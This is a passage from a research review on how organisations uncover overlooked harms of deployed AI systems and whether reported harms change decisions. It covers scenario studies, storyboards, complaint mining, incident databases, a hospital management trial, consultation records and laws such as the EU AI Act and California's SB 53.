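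A bigger gap in the evidence is that the trials did not put employees in front of their own superiors. Citizens in the kidney trial could criticise a professor or a company manager and never see them again, yet some were still afraid of looking uninformed. A caseworker at a joint workshop would have more to lose, so the kidney trial does not show that they would mention the irregular hours, let alone give the director's favourite option a 10.

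The early stages need little change, because people already score in separate interviews or panels before they meet. The workshop is harder to adapt. A facilitator could present the caseworkers' scores and reasons as those of a panel, without saying who gave which score, and take the director's questions back to them. This would protect individuals better than one-to-one conversations. But it would remove the face-to-face contact that seems to have changed so many citizens' minds, and a director may find it easier to dismiss a summary than a person.

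Organizers would also have to decide how much control the director should have, since the director may be paying for the exercise. Participants in multicriteria mapping are supposed to control how the results represent their views. Coburn and colleagues acknowledge that this can conflict with independent research when a participant comes from a powerful organization that wants to control the outcome. Like everyone else, the director should be able to correct and explain their own scores, but someone outside the director's line of command should choose the core options and write the report.

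## Which ways of asking bring hidden harms into an AI assessment?

Few organizations have the resources to run a full deliberative mapping exercise for every AI system, but each still has to ask somebody what could go wrong. The county office's director already knows about data breaches, so the office needs a way of asking that brings in harms missing from the director's list, such as applicants who give up because they can't reach a person. Researchers have recently tried giving people a written scenario or a storyboard to react to, having an AI system write the scenarios, and searching public complaints and records of past incidents.

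A method can miss real harms, or it can add entries to the risk register that aren't harms of the system. Few researchers have measured either kind of error. Those who compared their results with an existing list usually used one that experts had published, not a register written by a deployer's own managers.

### Choosing harms from a list

Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, used short written scenarios about AI systems for diagnosing disease and for hiring. Each scenario described one of five kinds of bias, such as training data that leaves out part of the population, and asked the reader to consider one of four parties. These were an individual patient or applicant, marginalised patient groups or applicants, the system's developer, and the hospital or company. This gave 40 combinations of subject, bias and party.

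The participants were 251 students at two European universities, most of them in science or computing. After a one-hour lecture on AI bias and harm, they read two scenarios and chose up to two harms for each from a list based on a published classification. GPT-4 answered the same questions, and the researchers pooled its answers with the students'.

Each subject has a matrix with a row for each party and a column for each bias. The table gives two of the five columns for diagnosis, with the share of respondents who chose each harm. Measurement bias means a system relies on a poor stand-in for what it should measure. Deployment bias means people use a system differently from how its designers intended.

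| Party | Measurement bias | Deployment bias |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Diminished health and well-being (63%) | Diminished health and well-being (47%), alienation (42%) |
| Patient groups | Stereotyping (79%), no chance to define their own identity (63%) | Stereotyping (42%) |
| Developer | Diminished health and well-being (56%) | Alienation, diminished health and well-being, loss of control (44% each) |
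| Hospital | Diminished health and well-being (53%) | Increased labor (50%) |

An assessor who fills in such a matrix has to consider each party in turn, including the developer, whom they might otherwise have overlooked. But a fixed list of harms can lack the right option. For the hospital, participants most often chose "diminished health and well-being" under measurement bias, although a hospital can't fall ill. Tantalaki and colleagues interpret this choice as damage to the hospital's reputation, for which the list had no separate option. Some participants also raised false alarms, choosing "technology-facilitated violence" for scenarios that contained no violence.

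A fixed list can't reveal a harm that isn't on it. The students also had to imagine being a hospital or a developer, so their answers don't show what people in those positions know. The statistical support is thin too, because in eight tests of whether people chose different harms for different biases, only the one for patient groups in diagnosis gave strong evidence. Four others were significant only at the loose 10% level. Chance alone would produce about one result at that level in eight tests, so the overall pattern is probably real, but many of the individual links may not be.

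### Showing people how the system works

Open questions can bring up harms that nobody has listed, but they are hard to answer without knowing how a system works. Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023) used storyboards to solve this problem in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, a study of an algorithm that a US county had used for more than two years to decide who got priority for housing.

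The algorithm uses county records to estimate the likelihood of three events if a person remains homeless over the next 12 months: more than four emergency room visits, at least one stay in a mental health hospital funded by Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), and at least one jail booking. It turns these predictions into a score from 1 to 10, which determines the person's place on the housing waitlists.

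Kuo and colleagues drew eight storyboards, each about one part of the design, such as what to predict or which data to use. They went through them with one participant at a time:

1. The first panels explained the choice that the designers had faced.
2. The next panel was blank, and the participant said what should go there.
3. The researcher shared a few answers from other participants, without names, and the participant responded to them.
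4. The last panel showed what the county had actually done, and the participant commented on it.

The blank panel serves the same purpose as asking for criteria before suggesting any in participatory appraisal.

Four county workers, five employees of nonprofit services and 12 people who were or had been homeless took part. They named harms that someone who knew only the algorithm would have had trouble guessing:

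- People who avoid public services leave few records, so their scores may be too low. One man in a lot of pain left a hospital after staff had searched him three times. As a county worker put it, "the lack of engaging in a service is not a lack of need".
- Someone who stops going to the emergency room may have moved into a tent and be in worse health than before.
- Free clinics and medical teams that work on the street don't keep track of people's medical records.
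- Survivors of domestic violence may give false details so that their abuser can't find them.

The participants' answers are more specific than "inaccurate scores," which a director could have written in a register without their help. The county can use the answers to decide whose scores to check, for example by comparing predictions for newly homeless people with what later happened to them. One service provider also questioned the aim of the scoring, because hospital stays and jail bookings seemed to measure "financial cost to systems that have power" more than harm to people.

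The county's leaders had noticed some harm to applicants themselves. They had replaced an earlier questionnaire partly because it asked about matters such as selling sex, which could force applicants to relive trauma. But county workers reported considerable doubt within the county that people without AI expertise could say anything useful about the algorithm. The study gives good reason to reject that view.

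Kuo and colleagues did not compare the answers with a list from the county's leaders, so we don't know which harms were new to the leaders. They also did not check how often each harm occurred. Participants sometimes disagreed. A nonprofit worker thought it was unfair for the algorithm to ignore race, while several homeless participants wanted it to ignore race. The researchers recruited homeless people through county workers and service providers, so they probably met few who avoid services. Participants were worried about the missing records of people in that group.

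Storyboards about a working system may come too late to change its purpose. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) therefore wrote *The Situate AI Guidebook*, a set of questions for public agencies to discuss before they decide to develop or adopt a tool. Over eight months they worked with 32 people, including leaders, developers and frontline workers at four US agencies and advocates from three community groups. This work produced 132 questions about the tool's goals, its social and legal effects, the limits of its data, and how the agency would govern it. Participants were especially drawn to questions about how people's views differ, such as on what problem the tool should solve or what makes a decision fair.

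One case they cite shows why an early discussion could help. Michigan's unemployment agency used a fraud detection system for more than two years before realizing that it had wrongly flagged over 90% of its cases. Somebody might have asked beforehand how the agency would find out about a false accusation. The agencies were only planning to pilot the guidebook when Kawakami and colleagues published it, so its questions show what people think an agency should discuss, but they don't show which harms the discussion would uncover. At five minutes per question, a group would need 11 hours to discuss them all, so most offices would have to choose among them.

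### Having an AI system write the scenarios

An AI system can write thousands of scenarios far more cheaply than researchers can hold interviews. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* compared the risks of AI agents that replace workers with those of agents that assist them. The researchers took 2,078 job tasks from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, and had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, write up to five risks of using an AI agent for each task. This produced 8,356 scenarios, each with a severity rating.

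The researchers then asked 45 workers in ten jobs to rate ten scenarios about their own job. On a scale from 1 to 5, their ratings averaged 4.03 for plausibility and 3.70 for usefulness, but only 2.96 for originality. Workers in the same job rated the same ten scenarios, so the 450 ratings cover about 100 scenarios, or 1.2% of the total. A second AI model rated all the scenarios.

Plausible scenarios can still be false alarms. A caseworker may find it plausible that an AI system would misread an applicant's income without knowing whether the office's system does. The researchers also did not ask the workers what the scenarios left out.

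They did find one gap when they added 222 real workplace incidents and 11 documented failures of AI agents and needed a new category for geopolitical and security risks. None of the 8,356 scenarios belonged in it, although the prompt had told the model to consider effects on society. A newer model might do better.

*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* also compares its categories with ten established classifications of AI risk. None of the ten fully covered two of its categories, operational failures and strategic failures, while nine fully covered discrimination. Both kinds of failure harm organizations. A director would probably think of a breakdown in operations without help, so a harm missing from expert lists can still be obvious to senior leaders.

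Loss of oversight is a better candidate for a hidden harm. In 1,420 scenarios (17%), workers stop questioning or checking what the agent produces. They may not notice that they have stopped, and their director would only see approvals continuing as usual. But GPT-4o-mini rated 79% of the scenarios about fading skills, the wider category that includes loss of oversight, as only "limited" in severity. An office that copied these ratings into its register would list the harm but probably not act on it.

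### Searching public complaints

People also describe harms when nobody has asked them. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026 on Reddit, a network of online forums where people mostly write under pseudonyms. The researchers used an AI model to pick out about 575,000 posts that seemed to describe harms of AI and sort them into 12 categories and 47 subcategories.

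They compared the result with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a list of 24 kinds of risk that experts had compiled from published work. Their categories fully covered 13 of the 24, partly covered eight and left out three, including the concentration of power. They also found harms that the expert list lacked, such as unequal treatment of gig workers, grief after a company changes or withdraws an AI companion, and extra work for employees whose employer adopts AI too early.

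In posts about early adoption, workers complained that executives ordered them to use AI without understanding its limits. In the researchers' paraphrase, one wrote that "the higher-ups live in some kind of dream world", and another that the people doing the work "have to figure it out alone". These complaints resemble the frontline worker's "death by a 1,000 cuts", but they made up a growing share of the posts over the 18 months. An organization can also learn about unsafe habits from such posts. One person had watched a junior colleague paste more than 200 customer records into a chatbot.

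Searching public posts for AI harms turns up many false alarms. The researchers checked 100 posts, half of which the model had picked out, and found that 70% of the picked posts really described an AI harm. They report that the model found 97% of the harms in this sample, but that overstates how well it did on the whole collection. The figures imply that it missed one harm among the 50 posts it had rejected. At that rate, it would have missed about 100,000 harms among the roughly five million posts it rejected overall, and found only about 80% of the total. This estimate depends on a single error, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

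Even the correct hits vary in value, since about 45% of the posts fell under user frustration, and much of that was routine complaints about products. Rowe and colleagues also note that Reddit's users tend to be younger, male, American and highly educated. An elderly applicant who can't get through to the county office is unlikely to post about it on Reddit, and few people there would discuss a system that only one county uses. The method would probably be more useful on the office's own complaints, since the researchers also designed it for support tickets and customer feedback.

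### Learning from past incidents

An organization may be able to foresee a harm that surprised another one. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that takes a description of a new product and suggests the most relevant of 2,034 past AI incidents. It scores each incident by how similar its description is to the product's and whether features such as the technology, field and intended users match. For each suggested incident, an AI model writes a scenario of how something similar could happen with the new product.

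The most relevant incident may come from another field. For a digital wallet that stores receipts, the tool suggested a case in which users of an AI companion service could see other people's private conversations. Similarly, the county office could learn from Robodebt by asking whether its own system ever spreads a year's income evenly across all months, including those without work.

Twenty-one students and researchers with some AI experience drew diagrams of how they would assess a product's risks, used the tool, and then revised the diagrams. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 qualities in the questionnaire. One said the incidents made it possible to justify an earlier judgment that had been "just like a gut feeling". There was no control group, so spending more time on the problem may have helped. Tang and colleagues also did not count how many real harms people found with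 and without the tool.

The researchers compared the tool with a simpler search based only on text similarity. GPT-4o chose the tool's suggestion in 212 of 246 pairs (86.2%). But the researchers had also trained the tool on GPT-4o's relevance ratings, so the test partly measures how well the tool learned to match those ratings. A human rater agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of 50 sampled pairs, which makes the result more credible.

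Participants pointed out what the tool's comparisons lacked. One noted that an incident about missing consent wouldn't apply to a company that already had consent. Others wanted to know which vulnerable groups an incident had affected, whether the law differed between countries, and how feasible the remedies were. The researchers added 13 features in response.

Incident collections are also limited to harms that someone noticed, reported and made public, so applicants who quietly give up would rarely appear in them.

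### Losing harms after someone has named them

Collecting many answers doesn't help if the organizers then drop the unusual ones. Tantalaki and colleagues kept a harm in their main matrix if at least half of the respondents chose it, or if it came first or nearly first. Suppose one applicant in six knows about a particular problem with the phone line, and the office asks 16 applicants chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them knows about it is about 95%, but the chance that at least half do is about 0.2%. So a cutoff of one half would almost always remove a harm that the interviews had very likely brought up. The researchers also published a full matrix with every harm that anyone chose, so such answers weren't lost entirely.

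Other methods lose rare harms in similar ways. Rowe and colleagues reduced the topics in their posts to about 43,000 and gave the AI model only the 20,000 most common to build categories from. This is reasonable for an overview of a huge collection, but a deployer looking for hidden harms should also read some of the rare topics.

Organizers can also remove harms because they don't see what to do about them. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, asked members of the public to read stories about harms of generative AI in the media and propose who should act. The researchers first ranked the harms by severity and other ratings. One researcher then replaced three of the top ten, including changes to job roles, with harms that policy seemed more likely to address. That suited a study of policy, but doing the same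 in a risk register would hide problems that have no easy remedy.

Adding a concern to a method doesn't guarantee that it will count for much. In the expanded version of RiskLens, a match on the vulnerable groups affected by an incident adds 0.193 to the score before its final conversion, while a match on deployment setting, such as a web or mobile app, adds 0.839. Participants had identified the concern about vulnerable groups, but its weight came from the training data.

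The county office could avoid these losses by keeping a second list of harms that only one or two people mentioned. A harm on this list may well be a false alarm, which the office can check by looking at some cases rather than holding a vote.

### How the methods compare

The table rates how well each method finds harms that a deployer's leaders have missed. The costs are rough estimates because the researchers mostly did not report them.

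| Method | Harms it can bring out | False alarms | Cost | Evidence that it finds hidden harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios with a fixed list (Tantalaki and colleagues) | Known harms to parties that an assessor might forget | Some, but no overall rate | Low once someone has written the scenarios | Weak, since students imagined the roles |
| Storyboards in private sessions (Kuo and colleagues) | Local harms that people know from experience | Unknown | High, with 38 hours of sessions for 21 people plus preparation | Moderate, since people named specific harms but nobody checked how often they occur |
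| Discussion questions (Kawakami and colleagues) | Problems with a tool's purpose before it exists | Unknown | About 11 hours per group at five minutes a question | None yet, since the agencies were still planning pilots |
| AI-written scenarios (*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*) | General risks of a job task | Unknown, since workers rated only qualities such as plausibility | Low | Weak, since the researchers did not ask workers what was missing |
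| Public posts (Rowe and colleagues) | Everyday and new harms of popular products | About 30% of the posts picked out | Low for computing, higher for checking | Moderate for popular products, weak for a local system |
| Past incidents (Tang and colleagues) | Harms that have happened elsewhere | Some incidents don't apply, but no overall rate | Up to two hours per person in the study | Weak, since there was no control group |

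The table can't show which method is best, because none of these researchers had comparable groups assess the same AI system using different methods and counted the harms each group found. AI-written scenarios and past incidents could help an office prepare its questions, but only the storyboard sessions asked people about a system that affected their own work or housing.

### Asking people who could get into trouble

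A caseworker who knows about a harm may not mention it if the director is listening. An office can make speaking up easier in several ways, though most of the evidence for them is indirect.

The best-supported method is to collect answers privately before any discussion. Psychologists have compared group discussion with working alone since the 1950s, mostly in brainstorming experiments. Groups who talk together usually produce fewer different ideas than the same number of people who work alone and then combine their lists. In a discussion, people have to wait their turn and may worry about what others think. These experiments mostly involved people of equal rank and harmless topics, so they can't show how much more a caseworker would hold back in front of a director. Kuo and colleagues kept some of the benefits of discussion by passing answers between people who never met, much as the Delphi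 method does for experts.

Separate sessions for each rank can also show that a warning isn't reaching managers, for example if all the caseworkers mention the phone line and no manager does. In a mixed meeting, a manager might simply agree, and the office would miss the gap. Kuo and colleagues held individual sessions because they expected people to speak less openly in front of others, but they did not test this. The Indonesian poverty trial found leaders' meetings as accurate as open ones at ranking households, which is a different task from naming problems.

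Anonymous answers, like the folded slips in participatory appraisal, are safer to give but harder to follow up. When Rowe and colleagues had their AI model label who was using the AI in each Reddit post, reviewers accepted only 67% of the labels, partly because many posts were vague. An anonymous note such as "the system gets incomes wrong" would also be vague, and the county office couldn't ask its writer for details. The office could instead let an outside facilitator know who wrote each note, ask which applicants the writer had in mind, and pass on the answer without the name.

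An outside facilitator might also get franker answers. Kuo and colleagues told participants that the researchers worked independently of the county, and one service provider went on to say that the county doesn't get "legitimate feedback on housing programs". The study doesn't show whether the provider would have said the same to a county employee. Outsiders also need help with the facts, and the researchers met county staff several times to make sure the storyboards described the algorithm correctly.

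Finally, the office can ask about workarounds instead of risks. In the housing study, county workers who distrusted a score could run a second assessment based on the applicant's own answers, although one said "we're really not supposed to do that". They could also file a special request, as one worker did for a person with schizophrenia who had lived in abandoned houses for two years and scored only 3. A question like "When did you last run the second assessment, and why?" is easier to answer than "What are the risks of this algorithm?", and workers answer it by describing a real case. The county could also count how often workers use the second assessment and for whom.

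But a workaround doesn't prove that the score was wrong. One homeless participant got housing through the second assessment and attributed this to being "a really good test taker". Workers need the most protection when they report workarounds, because they may be admitting that they broke a rule. If managers respond by banning the workaround, they lose the information and applicants lose their only way around a bad score.

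An office that wants better evidence could run a small trial, randomly dividing 24 caseworkers into six groups of four. Three groups would write down harms alone before talking, and the other three would start with a discussion. All six would get the same question and the same amount of time. Someone who doesn't know which group produced which harm would then merge the duplicates, remove everything already on the director's list and check the rest against a sample of cases. With only three groups on each side, one talkative person could decide the result, so the office should repeat the trial with the next system before relying on the result.

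## When do the harms people report change the decision?

Suppose the county office has asked its caseworkers and applicants in private, and its risk register now lists the people who give up and the incomes the AI system misreads. The director can still introduce the system unchanged. Few researchers have followed reported harms to see what came of them. The limited evidence suggests that reports are more likely to change something when a senior person has to deal with them, or when the law makes the agency get approval first. Asking for reports and then doing little about them can leave staff with a worse opinion of the organization.

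### Managers who visited the wards

Many hospitals in the United States and Britain send senior managers to the wards to hear about problems directly. Tucker and Singer (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, tested this practice in a randomized trial of 92 randomly chosen US hospitals. They assigned 24 to run a program of visits for 18 months from January 2005 and used the other 68 as controls.

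In each round, managers such as the chief executive and the head of nursing spent 30 minutes to two hours in one department, each watching a different process or member of staff. In half of the departments, they also held a meeting where staff could talk about safety. The managers then met the department head and some staff to decide which problems to tackle and who would be responsible. A round took about three months, and then the managers moved to another department. On average, departments listed 19 problems and acted on 11.

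Before and after the program, nurses rated four statements about whether quality and safety were improving, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average fell from 3.78 to 3.69 in the 56 work areas that had the program and stayed at 3.8 in the 138 control areas. After adjusting for differences such as hospital size and low starting scores, Tucker and Singer estimate that the program lowered the rating by 0.17 points, roughly as if one nurse in six had marked every statement one point lower. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.33 to −0.01, so the effect may have been tiny, but the improvement the researchers had predicted did not appear.

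The ratings measure nurses' opinions, not patients' safety. The hospitals refused to share their incident records, and when Tucker and Singer looked at clinical results published later, they found no significant relationship. Nurses may also have given lower ratings because the visits made them notice more problems. One hospital's safety officer said the program raised people's awareness, and "if they don't see resolutions, then it becomes a bone of contention".

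Tucker gives a similar explanation in Harvard School of Public Health's *'Management by Walking Around' programs in hospitals may do more harm* (2014), saying that the visits can backfire if they raise expectations that managers don't meet. If so, asking for reports could teach staff that speaking up is futile, one of the reasons Milliken's interviewees gave for keeping quiet.

Earlier research had been more encouraging, partly because it followed the hospitals that kept up the visits. In one project that Tucker and Singer describe, seven hospitals started visits and only two continued them for three years. Those two reported a better safety climate, but nobody reported results for the other five.

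### Which follow-up helped?

Departments differed widely around the average, so Tucker and Singer compared departments in the program by what they did with the problems they had collected. The table shows how many points higher or lower the change in nurses' ratings was when a share was 100% instead of 0%. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

| What the department did | Departments compared | Difference in rating |
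|---|---|---|
| Share of solved problems that were easy to solve | 24 | +1.00* |
| Share of the top-scoring problems that it solved | 24 | −0.22 |
| Share of problems for which a senior manager was responsible | 58 | +0.79* |
| Share of all problems that it solved | 58 | +0.12 |

Few departments differed by anything like 100 percentage points. A more typical difference is 27 points for easy problems and 23 points for senior managers' responsibility, which would go with ratings about 0.27 and 0.18 points higher. (Tucker and Singer's text attributes the full 1.00 and 0.79 to these smaller differences, but the ratings didn't vary enough between departments for that to be plausible.)

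Staff scored each problem by multiplying its severity (1 to 10) by its frequency (1 to 3), much as in a risk register. Solving the highest-scoring problems made no detectable difference, but 21 of the 24 departments solved theirs, which left only three for comparison. So the result is poor evidence that big problems don't matter.

Nurses' ratings also favour easy fixes. Staff notice a new cart for protective equipment, but preventing a fatal drug error doesn't change their opinion because they never see the error. The table also doesn't quite fit Tucker and Singer's explanation that ratings depend on taking action, since the share of all problems solved had no clear relationship with the ratings. Ratings may depend more on which problems staff see managers deal with, and on who deals with them.

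The researchers randomized the visits but not the follow-up. A hospital whose senior managers take responsibility for problems is probably well run in other ways too, which could explain the better ratings. The results on easy problems come from just eight hospitals.

Tucker and Singer's observations help explain the statistics. In one emergency department, a manager spent a whole safety meeting collecting staff's views on priorities, leaving no time for solutions. The department solved none of its problems, and its average rating fell from 4.4 to 3.0. In another, 13 of the 22 problems were the managers' own audit points, such as staff not washing their hands, and nine of the solutions were to "educate staff". By contrast, nurses on one ward complained that two people couldn't prepare medicines at once in the tiny medication room. The chief operating officer watched them try, and the hospital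 moved the work to a larger room. The ward's rating rose from 3.6 to 4.7.

One lesson for the county office is to ask only as many people as it can answer. If 50 caseworkers each report two problems and the office can fix five a month, the last problem waits 20 months. If the office starts with one unit of ten, the last problem waits four months. The office can fix simple problems, such as a wrong number on a letter, without scoring them. Wrong denials need a different approach because they are harder to fix and more important. Tucker and Singer think organizations need both approaches, with specialists working on major problems while frontline staff solve smaller ones.

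### Which comments survive in official records?

The nurses could at least see whether the medication room had moved, but applicants and other members of the public often know only what an agency publishes. Pandey and Saxena (2026) argue in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* that agencies' records keep the comments that would not limit the agency and lose the ones that would.

They call this the "legibility trap". They argue that an agency can only account for what it has documented, and that it chooses the categories, such as attendance figures or coded feedback, before anyone has spoken. Objections to using a system at all, or to how the agency treats a community, don't fit these categories, so they go unrecorded. On this view, a friendlier facilitator or a better workshop wouldn't help, because the categories already determine what the agency can account for.

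Pandey and Saxena analysed 22 documents, including contracts, evaluations, laws and news reports, on three uses of technology by US local governments. For each document they noted who speaks, how it describes the public's contribution and the agency's decision, and where the public's views appear. They also looked for points people had made elsewhere that the official documents left out.

Eight documents concern the risk score for child-welfare calls in Allegheny County. In a question-and-answer document, the county says it sought community input in meetings, including six about the project. An evaluation lists the participants as agency staff and leaders, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the eight documents mentions participation by the families whose records the tool uses.

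The evaluation reports that people at the meetings discussed whether the tool would collect new data about families, and presenters explained that it used only data the county already had. In a 2019 study, affected families raised a more basic objection, that such tools treat poverty as a sign of bad parenting. According to Pandey and Saxena, the county's documents never record this objection as something to consider, accept or reject. An ethical review for the county focused on accuracy. The county's 2024 evaluation also examined racial gaps in screening, which the screeners had kept from widening, but not whether poverty should count as risk.

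Detroit's police signed a contract for facial recognition software in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. Opponents spoke at several council hearings. At the September 2020 vote on extending the contract, the organizer Tawana Petty said the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. A councilmember who supported the contract said victims of crime want "any and all tools that are possibly available". The council extended the contract. Pandey and Saxena argue that the council had reduced a criticism of how the city treats Black residents to a mere preference, which other considerations could then outweigh.

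In 2021 Detroit passed an ordinance that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city adopts new surveillance technology. But the police can go ahead without approval in "exigent circumstances", and they decide what those are. Petty expected them to use the exception repeatedly.

Pandey and Saxena also describe a harm from consultation itself. People who testify for years without getting a real answer may stop believing they can influence politics at all. The evidence is mainly Petty's remark that she was "beyond exhausted", so this is more a hypothesis than a finding. It does fit the trial, in which nurses' ratings fell after managers asked for their concerns.

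### Review before approval in Oakland

In Oakland, California, residents campaigned against a surveillance centre at the port, and in 2016 the city set up a Privacy Advisory Commission of nine volunteers. Under a later ordinance, any department must get the city council's approval before it acquires surveillance technology. Before approving, the council must consider the commission's recommendation and find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs.

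In Allegheny County, the meetings were something the agency chose to hold. In Oakland, the police can't lawfully buy the technology until the review has taken place. Pandey and Saxena identify four conditions that made this possible:

- The law gave the council the power to refuse before any particular proposal came up.
- The reviewers were independent of the police.
- The agency had to justify the technology, rather than residents having to prove that it was harmful.
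- The agency had to report every year on how it was using the technology.

But the commission can only make recommendations, so the council may hear its objections and approve the technology anyway. In a 2021 lawsuit, the campaign group Secure Justice claimed that the police and the City Attorney's Office had broken the ordinance by withholding documents the commission had requested. The volunteers had no full-time staff to press departments for information, and departments could still withhold it despite the commission's strong legal position. The Ombudsman in the Robodebt case similarly relied on the departments under investigation.

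Even so, the ordinance gave residents legal recourse that people in Allegheny County lacked. When the police failed to cooperate, Secure Justice could sue over a breach of the law instead of complaining that the city had not listened.

### How far do three cases go?

Pandey and Saxena's claim is plausible, but their documents support it unevenly. The evidence is strongest in Allegheny County, where several official accounts of the consultation leave out the same objection. But the Allegheny tool's designers knew what affected families thought, because two of the researchers behind the 2019 study had helped develop the tool. Leaving out a known objection is a different failure from never learning of it, and better record-keeping alone might not prevent such omissions.

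In Detroit, the source for Petty's testimony is a report by the radio station WDET, not the council's minutes, so it can't show what the official record left out. Pandey and Saxena's summary of the case also lists opposition to the contract among what Detroit documented. The council seems to have heard the objection and overruled it. Elected councillors are entitled to do this, and some residents may have wanted the cameras. The case is therefore better evidence of who had the votes than of what the records left out.

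All three of the study's cases concern technology that an agency went on to use or a law about such technology, so the study would miss any agency that dropped a tool because people objected. For example, the director described earlier who opposed a child-maltreatment score stopped it without any ordinance, but that director had the authority to do so.

Pandey and Saxena say a consultation would refute their argument if it gave a community real control over a public AI system without outside legal authority, but they found none in the research they reviewed. A better test would use recordings of meetings at many agencies, including some that abandoned their plans, to list every objection and check which ones appear in the official record and which ones changed something. Two people coded all 22 documents and settled their differences by discussion, but they did not publish how often they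 had agreed beforehand.

The evidence from Oakland is also limited. Pandey and Saxena show that the commission had a right to be heard before the city made a decision, which is valuable, but they do not report how many proposals the city rejected or changed after the commission's review.

The county office can still use the idea. It could add a row to its register for "Don't use the system", with the reasons people gave and a written answer from the director. It could also decide in advance what would stop the system. For example, the director could promise to suspend it if a recheck of 200 randomly chosen denials finds more than 10 wrong. The recheck would trigger a suspension about 93% of the time if 8% of all denials are wrong, and about 4% of the time if 3% are. A promise made before anyone knows the result is harder to reinterpret, particularly if somebody other than the director runs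 the recheck.

### Who has a legal say?

Few places have a law like Oakland's, but other rules address some of the same issues. The table shows what each one requires when an organization plans or uses an AI system.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who must be informed | Who must be consulted | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26(7) | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest | Employees subject to the system and their representatives | Nobody | Nobody |
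| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Applies from December 2027 | The market surveillance authority | Nobody | Nobody |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 35(9) | In force | Nobody | People whose data the organization uses, or their representatives, "where appropriate" | Nobody |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Voluntary | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
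| German Works Constitution Act | In force | The works council | The works council | The works council, if the system can monitor employees |
| California's SB 53 (AI developers only) | In force | Senior officers and directors, about staff's safety reports | Nobody | Nobody |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed its duties for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, these duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's third annex, such as decisions about public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Until December 2027, a European benefits office can follow Articles 26 and 27 as good practice, but doesn't have to.

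Paragraph 7 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Because the duty is only to inform, an employer could meet it by sending an email the day before the launch. The affected workers are those who will be "subject to the use" of the system, which clearly includes a caseworker whose performance the AI rates, but perhaps not one who only receives its recommendations about applicants. Paragraph 11 entitles applicants to know that such a system makes or helps make decisions about them.

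Paragraph 5 matters more to people who report harms. If a deployer has reason to think that using a system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities. A well-documented warning from a caseworker could give the deployer such a reason. But the deployer decides for itself whether it has one, so a director who doesn't believe the caseworker may leave the system running.

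*Article 27* of the EU AI Act requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and some banks and insurers to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The article doesn't mention consulting anyone. *Recital 96*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says only that deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organizations. The deployer must send its results to the market surveillance authority, which checks compliance, but doesn't need the authority's approval. In similar cases, the deployer can rely on an earlier assessment or one by the system's provider.

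The AI Act leaves workers' other rights in place. *Recital 92*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers to existing duties under EU or national law to inform and consult employees, such as those in a 2002 directive. According to the European Parliament's *Workers' right to information, consultation and participation*, none of the EU directives on this subject applies to public administrations, so the consultation rights of caseworkers in a public benefits office depend on their country's law.

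Article 35(9) of the GDPR comes closest to a general duty to ask affected people. An organization that carries out a data protection impact assessment must seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate", as long as this doesn't harm commercial or public interests or security. These exceptions help explain why so many privacy professionals told Wairimu and colleagues that consultation is rare. In their guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities advise organizations to record their reasons if they don't ask, or if they go ahead against the views they received. Under Article 36, an organization that can't reduce a high risk must consult the data protection authority, which can ban the use of the data.

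ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, advises organizations on how to assess an AI system's effects on individuals and society, including how to identify the people it affects and document foreseeable harms to them. The 2023 version of the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends collecting and using feedback from people outside the team that built or deployed the system, and giving affected communities ways to report problems and appeal. An organization can claim to follow either one without giving anybody the right to be heard. A buyer could change that by putting the recommendations in a contract.

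German works councils, which employees elect to represent them, have the strongest rights in the table. An employer must inform the council about plans to use AI and discuss the effects on employees. If a system can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, the employer also needs the council's agreement to introduce it. If they can't agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides, so the council can delay a system and negotiate its conditions but can't veto it outright. Public offices have staff councils instead, under separate laws.

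The right to refuse covers monitoring of employees but not harm to customers, so a bank's works council couldn't block a system just because it turns down the wrong loan applicants. The council could still help those applicants indirectly. Many AI systems record how often each employee overrules them, so they can monitor performance. The council could insist that the bank never use these figures to judge individuals. Employees would then have less to fear from disagreeing with the system, unlike the Allegheny screeners who rationed their disagreements.

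California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of companies that develop the most advanced AI models if their work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not cover, for example, a caseworker at a county that buys one of these models. Employers may not punish covered employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the authorities or to a manager. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously, send them monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports and responses with officers and directors at least quarterly.

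### What reaches the boards of AI developers?

SB 53's quarterly reports address a weakness researchers found in AI developers' own rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers on 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%.

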